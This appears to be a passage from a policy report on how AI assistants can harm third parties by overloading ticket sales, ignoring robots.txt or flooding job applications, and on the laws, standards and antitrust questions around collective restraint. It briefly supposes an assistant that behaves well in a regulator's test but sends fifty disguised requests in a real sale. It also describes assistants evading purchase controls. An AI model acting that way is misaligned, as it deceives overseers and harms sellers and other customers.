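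Monitoring is weak too. According to the measurement firm ScalePost, only 0.15% of the roughly 1 billion requests that the four companies' crawlers made to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days were for robots.txt. Digiday cites this as a sign that the crawlers rarely check the file. But 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million requests, or nearly 1,000 a day for each property, and a crawler can read the file once and then fetch thousands of pages. Readers can learn little from the figure about whether the crawlers obeyed the file, and nothing about what the companies later did with the pages.

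Alex Springer, technical lead at the publishers' coalition SPUR, says the companies are using their "collective weight" to turn an unreviewed draft into a standard that falls short of what publishers need. He also objects that the draft treats silence as permission to train. Kelley's document has no official standing at the IETF and will expire on 3 May 2027 unless he replaces it. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* reports that Google links the line to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which relies on robots.txt for publishers' opt-outs. The companies may have moved together partly because a regulator was pushing all of them.

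### Promises about building AI that depend on rivals

AI companies have also attached conditions about their rivals to promises about how carefully they build and release powerful models. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets safeguards for models that could cause severe harm. A new clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

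In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped that promise for cases where the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. This leakage argument is strongest when rivals are close behind.

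Both companies' conditions protect them from holding back alone, but neither commits them to do more once others join, as the threshold in the job-assistant example does. OpenAI's clause lets it do less if a rival does less, and OpenAI decides whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. If two developers had such clauses, a mistaken judgement by one could lead both to lower their standards in turn, although OpenAI's promise to stay above the rival would limit how far OpenAI's standards fell.

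In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps, the first of which was to place independent evaluators inside each company. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes their access as ongoing and similar to an employee's. An agreement needs monitoring, and these evaluators could provide it because they could see a secret training run that outsiders would miss.

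Amodei also wanted a waiver from antitrust law so that rival companies could discuss an agreement to slow development. Within hours, OpenAI's Sam Altman, xAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had each backed a version of the idea, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded to the call without endorsing it. According to Clubic, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product. That may be true when the danger is to the buyer, but it doesn't apply to an assistant that harms only strangers, since its buyer has nothing to complain about.

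### Would American law allow it?

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that opponents could describe a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, outright. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition. Safety doesn't automatically count as such a benefit. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

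Officials have been sceptical of a special antitrust exemption for AI. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming, offering to meet any leading AI company with a concern. He said on 17 September that none had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reported that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

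Woodward also said the government was considering updating its 2014 cybersecurity guidance, which told companies that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains why that guidance may not extend to a slowdown. Warning a competitor about a vulnerability leaves both companies free to decide what to sell and when, but an agreement about release dates, product features or the pace of development limits that freedom.

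Most antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications", the same complaint the government made in 1969. Another thought that even weighing safety benefits against lost competition would go beyond the agencies' expertise and invite similar arguments for other good causes. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts and the question, so their answers aren't a poll of the profession.

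Some lawyers think antitrust law could leave room for such agreements. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition in the long run, Clubic reports. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks that AI companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down. He says they could have stressed shared safety protocols instead, with slower releases as a consequence. This difference goes beyond wording and is close to the one between CECED's agreement and the carmakers' alleged agreement.

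A company can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. The department answers in a "business review letter", a practice it recently revived, according to Phelan, Folio and Worth's *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (2026). The letter doesn't stop private parties from suing, and Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among AI developers to slow progress. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had issued no replacement by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel*.

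Limits on how assistants behave have received much less legal attention than a slowdown. The safest route is probably an open technical standard that any developer may adopt, such as one ticket request per customer. Rival companies adopted TCP's slow-down rule through the IETF in much the same way. One of the Chamber's experts suggested a standards organisation for AI safety. But Mondaq advises cooperating companies to keep making their own decisions, and a developer that adopts the standard alone has no assurance that its rivals will follow. A promise that takes effect only when four rivals have signed would give that assurance, but it is more likely to attract a lawsuit because it ties each company's decision to its competitors'.

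## When has restraint needed a law, and could a law work for assistants?

A law can assure a developer that its rivals will hold back, which a voluntary standard can't. Companies that obey a law also avoid most of the antitrust trouble, because they haven't made an agreement with one another. But some products have become more considerate without a law. The histories of cars, privacy settings, spray cans and tuna help show when a law was necessary.

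### Smog and the car buyer

In the early 1950s, scientists found that petrol vapour reacting in sunlight caused much of the smog in Los Angeles. Drivers breathed the smog too, but a driver who cleaned up only her own car would have noticed no difference. Los Angeles County had about three million cars in 1958. Suppose a control device cost $150, and the cleaner air from fitting one to every car would have been worth $500 to each driver. If everyone had bought the device, each driver would have gained $350. A driver who bought it alone would have paid $150 for cleaner air worth about a sixtieth of a cent to her.

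California's legislators expected this problem. A state committee's 1959 report listed buyers' opposition among the obstacles to smog devices and estimated that the cheapest device would cost $125 to $200. Carmakers included the report in *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), a collection of official documents they gave the US Supreme Court.

A later trial seemed to support the committee's view. Around 1970, General Motors advertised that its dealers would soon offer a low-cost emission-control kit for older cars. The company reportedly sold only a few hundred kits in a trial in Phoenix, at around $20 each.

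Carmakers did adopt one control voluntarily. They fitted a valve that controls fumes from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine, to all new cars in California in 1961 and nationwide in 1963, according to *Analysis of Auto Industry and Consumer Response to Regulations and Technological Change* (Chen, Abeles and colleagues, 2004). Exhaust controls were more expensive, and the government alleged in its 1969 lawsuit that carmakers had agreed not to install devices ahead of one another.

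### The catalytic converter

California limited car exhaust starting with the 1966 model year, and the federal government followed two years later. The Clean Air Act of 1970 then required 1975 cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than the 1970 limits allowed. Congress deliberately chose levels that existing technology couldn't reach.

General Motors told Senator Edmund Muskie, in a letter reprinted in the Congressional Record, that meeting the 1975 emission standards in time "simply is not technologically possible". Chrysler warned in 1973 advertisements that the rules could add $1,300 to the cost of buying and running a car for five years. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader replied in *I Think I Can't, I Think I Can't* that two small Japanese companies, Honda and Toyo Kogyo (now Mazda), had already met the standards in government tests.

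The government still gave the industry more time and set easier interim limits for 1975. Most companies met those limits with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe that turns carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons into carbon dioxide and water. About 85% of 1975 models had one, and 90% did by 1977. Most of the remaining cars came from small foreign manufacturers that used different engines.

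The table gives the federal limits that Chen and colleagues list, in grams per mile.

| Model year | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls (typical emissions) | 8.7 | 90 | 3.4 |
| 1970 | 4.1 | 34 | No limit |
| 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

By 1981 the limits for new cars were 95% below the original level for hydrocarbons, 96% for carbon monoxide and 71% for nitrogen oxides. Older or badly maintained cars emitted more. The law professor Ann Carlson (2026) writes in *California declared war on smog in the 1970s* that today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, and she credits the catalytic converter. Because lead damages converters, they also gave refiners a reason to remove this poison from petrol.

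The equipment added an estimated $875 to $1,350, in 2002 dollars, to the cost of a 1981 car. Yet Chen and colleagues found that the regulations had only a minor effect on total car sales, and that prices didn't closely follow the added cost. One study they cite suggests that manufacturers paid the full cost in the first year and passed two-thirds of it on to buyers in the second. But oil shocks and recessions hit the market in the same years, so the exact effect on sales is unknown.

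A buyer who didn't want to pay for cleaner exhaust couldn't avoid the expense by choosing another new car. The law applied to every car sold, whether its manufacturer was in Detroit or Hiroshima, and a violation could cost the manufacturer up to $10,000 per car.

### Rules for owners worked less well

California also tried to make drivers add emission controls to cars they already owned. A 1963 law required owners of used cars to fit a crankcase device during 1965. Owners complained of engine damage, poor workmanship and excessive charges. A witness told legislators in August 1964 that the state board had received more than 20,000 complaints about four million devices, or about 0.5%, but he assumed that many unhappy owners had never written in.

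Early in 1965, legislators suspended the requirement with an emergency law, saying it had caused "great concern and confusion". They then narrowed it so that cars from 1955 to 1962 needed the device only when they changed hands in certain counties. The companies that reprinted these documents were resisting a demand to retrofit their old cars, so they had reason to choose unflattering documents, but the state did suspend and narrow the requirement.

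A later law to reduce nitrogen oxides from older cars had a different flaw. According to the enthusiast site Curbside Classic's *1967 Buick Electra 225 Lowered NOx*, it required owners to install an approved device regardless of how the car ran afterward. Companies competed to sell the cheapest device, and the most common kit included two rubber caps and some stickers. Some owners removed their devices between inspections.

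A similar rule for assistants could produce a setting labelled "considerate mode" that does almost nothing. A rule that limited the number of requests an assistant sends to a ticket seller would be harder to satisfy with a label alone. It would also be easier to enforce against a few developers than against millions of fans.

### Two signals with the same purpose

Privacy signals are a cleaner comparison, because two similar technologies had different legal backing. In 2011, browsers began to offer a setting called Do Not Track, which added a line to each web request asking the site not to track the user across the web. It was like robots.txt with the roles reversed, since the user was asking and the website was supposed to hold back.

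No law required websites to obey the Do Not Track signal, and most ignored it. When Microsoft turned the signal on by default in Internet Explorer 10, advertising groups argued that it no longer expressed a user's choice. The signal's standards group closed in January 2019 without an agreed standard in general use.

California passed a law in 2013 that made websites disclose how they responded to the Do Not Track signal. A site could comply by writing in its privacy policy that it didn't respond. Disclosure put little pressure on companies because few people read those policies.

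Global Privacy Control, launched in 2020, is technically almost as simple. A browser that uses it sends the line `Sec-GPC: 1` with each request. But California's privacy law gives people the right to stop businesses selling their data, and its regulations require businesses to treat such a signal as a request to do so. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle the state's claims, including that it had ignored the signal. In 2025, the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million in a case that also involved opt-out signals.

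These penalties show that the signal has legal force, but also that large companies were still ignoring it years after the rule took effect. Two cases can't show how many websites obey the signal.

The law initially required websites to recognise the signal but didn't require browser makers to provide it, as the law firm BCLP explains in *How the California Opt Me Out Act Will Impact the AdTech Ecosystem* (2025). Some provided it anyway, including the makers of Firefox and Brave. Google, which makes Chrome, earns most of its money from advertising and had little reason to join them.

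Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Opt Me Out Act in October 2025. He had vetoed a similar bill a year earlier, according to TrueVault's *New CA Law Mandates Support for Opt-Out Signals*. Every browser, on computers and phones, must include an opt-out signal by 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California's Opt Me Out Act* (2026). Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025) quotes the act's requirement that the setting be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure". Users still have to turn it on, so many will probably leave it off.

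Under California's law, a browser maker that provides an opt-out signal isn't liable if a website ignores it, according to IAPP's *California governor signs new law requiring in-browser opt-out preference signal*. The same division of responsibility would suit robots.txt, because website owners already provide the signal and a law could make assistants' developers liable for ignoring it.

### Spray cans and tuna changed without waiting for a law

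In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that propelled the contents of many spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them. Other companies switched too, and some shoppers bought pump sprays and roll-on deodorants instead. CFC use in American spray cans had fallen by roughly half, or by some estimates two-thirds, before the federal ban took effect in late 1978.

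The threat of a law probably caused some of that decline. Oregon passed its own ban in 1975, and federal agencies announced in 1976 that they intended to restrict CFCs. But the switch was also easy, because propellants such as butane were cheaper. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners had no such cheap replacement, and they kept using CFCs despite the same publicity until governments agreed to limit production in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

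Tuna companies acted faster. In the eastern Pacific, fishing crews caught yellowfin tuna by setting nets around the dolphins that swam above them, and many dolphins drowned. A campaigner who had worked on a tuna boat secretly filmed this, television stations broadcast the film, and campaigners organised a boycott. On 12 April 1990, StarKist promised to stop buying tuna caught this way. Its two largest American rivals, Bumble Bee and Chicken of the Sea, made similar promises the same day.

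StarKist was therefore alone in its restraint for only a few hours. It could buy tuna from other fisheries for slightly more per can and label it "dolphin safe." Some of the benefit was lost because foreign fleets could still fish around dolphins and sell their catch in other countries.

Later in 1990, Congress passed a law that defined which tuna companies could call dolphin safe. Companies could still sell other tuna without the label, but a cheaper rival could no longer falsely claim that its tuna was dolphin safe. A similar law could help assistants, because a developer that promises to honour robots.txt gains little if a rival can make the same promise and break it unnoticed.

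### What separates the four cases

| Product | Cost to the buyer | Could buyers see who held back? | Publicity | Sellers | What changed conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission controls | Hundreds of dollars per car | No | Heavy, but about smog in general | Four main American carmakers | Legal limits |
| Privacy signals | Almost nothing | Hardly at all | Little outside the industry | A few browser makers and millions of websites | Legal force for the signal |
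| CFC-free spray cans | None, or a small saving | Yes, from labels and packaging | Heavy | Many brands | Consumer concern, cheap substitutes and the threat of a ban |
| Dolphin-safe tuna | A few cents per can | Yes, from the label | Heavy, with a boycott | Three main brands | A boycott and one company's pledge |

The two successes combined low cost, a visible difference between products and a public scandal. Having few sellers wasn't enough, since the car industry was about as concentrated as the tuna industry. A low cost to the buyer wasn't enough either. Do Not Track cost users nothing, but websites and advertisers stood to lose money by obeying it, and users couldn't tell which ones did. Four cases can't establish a rule, and these differ in more ways than the table lists.

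A cap on job applications resembles emission controls, because the user bears a burden that mostly benefits others. Honouring robots.txt is closer to Do Not Track, because the user rarely sees whether an assistant obeys. A scandal about assistants that crash ticket sites could make shoppers care, but it would probably have to name the assistants responsible. Smog was well known for decades, but that did not lead drivers to buy emission-control kits.

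### A duty on every developer

The most direct rule, modeled on the car standards, would require every company that offers an assistant in a country to build in the same restraint. This would end the developers' dilemma for the companies it covered. In the earlier example of five job-assistant companies, a mandatory limit would put all five in the last row of the table, where each gains $2 million a month, and none could gain by staying out.

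The rule would have to be specific. American courts can strike down a law that doesn't give people of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to understand what it forbids. "Do not contribute to congestion" might fail that test, while "send no more than one request per customer to a ticket sale" probably wouldn't. Lawmakers would therefore need separate rules for tickets, job applications and web pages, and have to revise them as websites changed.

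Regulators would also need a way to measure compliance. The 1970s rules worked partly because a laboratory could measure a car's exhaust. A regulator could similarly set up a dummy ticket sale, ask each assistant for two seats and count the requests. But if an assistant behaves well in the test and then sends fifty requests in a real sale from addresses that hide its name, the seller may never find out which assistant sent them.

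Road advice is harder to test because a regulator can't tell from a single route what share of drivers an app diverts. An app that diverts half its users would still send the others along the main road. The regulator would need the provider's own records for thousands of trips.

Open-weight models are a larger gap. Their developers publish them for anyone to download, and whoever runs one chooses the software that sends its requests. A duty on the developer wouldn't control that software. Someone could also run an agent on a home computer without buying an assistant. California's trouble with used cars suggests that inspecting those computers one by one would be hard.

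A foreign company might have no office or money within the regulator's reach. Car regulators could stop a non-compliant import at the border, but people can download an assistant. Governments could pressure app stores and payment firms that deal with the company, though this wouldn't stop it from offering a free program on a website.

The law can still work despite its gaps if few people use them. In the lottery for ten tables, suppose the law leaves only 10 of the 1,000 diners with assistants that enter ten times. The restaurant then receives 1,090 entries, so a law-abiding diner's chance is 0.92%, close to the 1% she would have if nobody cheated. When 100 diners had such assistants, her chance was only 0.5%.

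But each person who breaks the rule gains more when others obey. The ten cheats would each have a 9.2% chance of getting a table, 8.3 percentage points above everyone else's. If a table is worth $50 to a diner, cheating is worth about $4.13 per evening. A regulator that caught one cheat in a hundred would have to fine each one it caught at least $413 to remove the temptation. A government might hesitate to impose a fine that large over a restaurant table.

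### A ban on the conduct

A law can ban harmful conduct by anyone instead of telling developers how to design assistants. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 does this for American ticket sales. It bans bypassing the technical controls that ticket sellers use to enforce their published purchase limits or their rules on the order of purchase. It also restricts selling tickets obtained that way.

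The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the act and has brought three groups of cases against ticket brokers.

| Defendants | Alleged conduct | Penalty | Amount payable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three New York brokers, 2021 | Bought more than 150,000 tickets, using automated software and false accounts | Over $31 million | $3.7 million |
| Key Investment Group, 2025 | Bought more than 107,000 tickets in 14 months and had over 13,000 accounts | None when the court let the case proceed in April 2026 | – |
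| Elite Events, 2026 | Broke purchase limits for more than 2,400 events | Over $10.7 million | $300,000 |

According to the FTC, the first brokers had to pay about 12% of their penalty, and Elite Events under 3%, because they couldn't afford the rest. The National Consumers League, a consumer group, noted that the 2025 suit was only the second time in nearly a decade that the agency had enforced the act. Enforcement has since picked up. In March 2026, the head of the agency's consumer protection bureau named the act as a priority, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026* (2026), and the agency sued Elite Events in July.

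The money at stake helps explain why brokers took the risk. The FTC alleges that Key Investment Group used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for one Taylor Swift concert and resold them for $119,227, or about $437 each. The accounts averaged fewer tickets than the limit of six, so a seller that checked each account separately would have seen nothing unusual.

In *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), the federal district court in Maryland rejected the company's argument that the act covers only people who use bots, because the act applies to "any person" and mentions bots only in its title. The company also argued that Ticketmaster had condoned its purchases. The judge said the act applies no matter how vigorously a seller enforces its policies, but he did not yet decide what Ticketmaster had encouraged. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he had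 to assume that the FTC's allegations were true.

On this reading, the act covers ordinary fans' assistants, but only if they evade a control. Suppose a seller gives each customer one place in an online queue, and a fan's assistant uses fifty internet addresses to take fifty places. The act probably forbids that, even if the fan buys only two seats. If the site doesn't limit requests and the assistant sends fifty, it has evaded nothing, although it has added just as much to the load.

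It isn't clear who would pay. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's assistant as the shopper's tool under a different law, and a court that took the same view here might hold the fan responsible. The Maryland judge said that people who write a bot's code could also cause the harm that the act addresses, but he didn't have to decide when a developer is liable. Civil penalties also require actual knowledge of the violation, or circumstances from which a court can infer it, and a fan who asked for two tickets may not have known how her assistant got them.

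Such a ban covers open-weight models and home-made agents as well as commercial ones, since it doesn't depend on who built the software. The difficulty is finding the people behind them. According to the FTC, Elite Events employed hundreds of agents, many of them abroad, and used services that made its purchases seem to come from different customers in different places. The agency could sue because the company and its owners were in the United States. A broker based elsewhere, or 10,000 fans who each sent fifty requests, would be much harder to pursue.

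The act also covers only events, not restaurant tables. European Union law is narrower for tickets. It bans traders from reselling tickets they bought by using software to get around purchase limits, so it doesn't cover a fan who uses the same software to get her own seats.

### A cap where the harm occurs

A cap applied where people use an assistant's output doesn't need to identify the assistant. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, introduced such a cap after some researchers submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, most of them apparently written with AI. Since September 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one lead researcher.

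NIH's cap of six applications per researcher puts rival assistants on equal terms. A researcher whose assistant would write 40 applications can still submit only six, so she has no reason to prefer it to one that stops at six. The cap applies whether the assistant is an open-weight model on her laptop or a service from a foreign company. NIH can enforce it without detecting AI, because it counts the applications that name each researcher.

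The cap has drawbacks. A few researchers with seven good ideas must drop one, even if they didn't use AI. A laboratory could also submit extra work under a colleague's name, though that would use up one of her own six places.

NIH's cap works because NIH receives all the applications it wants to limit. No single organization receives all job applications, so a job seeker could send one to each of 500 employers without exceeding any employer's cap. Limiting the total would require a shared register of everybody's applications, which would give whoever ran it a detailed record of who wants to leave their job. A job board could count the applications sent through its own site, but not those sent directly to employers.

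NIH can also count people more easily than a ticket seller can, because it deals with named researchers at institutions it already funds. Key Investment Group allegedly used 13,000 accounts to get around per-person ticket limits.

Governments can put a price on road use instead. In the earlier example with a 75-minute detour, the thirty-first driver on the main road saved 5.4 minutes and delayed the others by a total of 48 minutes. If she values her time at $12 an hour, her saving is worth $1.08, so a $2 toll would lead even an assistant that serves only its user to recommend the detour. New York began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025, and a navigation app has to include that charge to find its user the cheapest trip.

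A toll applies equally to every assistant, but it burdens poorer drivers more, and a city has to build a system to collect it. A government that required websites to charge for requests would also have to decide who keeps the money, because a ticket seller paid for each request would have less reason to discourage requests.

### Is any assistant under such a duty today?

No law in force in December 2026 appears to impose a general duty on AI assistants to hold back for the common good, though several come close in particular settings. The BOTS Act bars an assistant's user, and perhaps its developer, from evading a ticket seller's controls. European rules require developers of general-purpose models to respect publishers' objections to training on their work, but those rules don't cover which pages an assistant later opens for a user.

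The most common AI safety laws address different harms. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which do not include an assistant sending fifty requests for two concert tickets.

California's browser law may affect some assistants directly from 1 January 2027, because several AI companies now make browsers. Perplexity, for example, will presumably have to add the privacy signal to the settings of its browser, Comet. Comet's users could then tell every website they visit not to sell their data. The assistant in the same browser would still be free to ignore a website's request to keep machines out.
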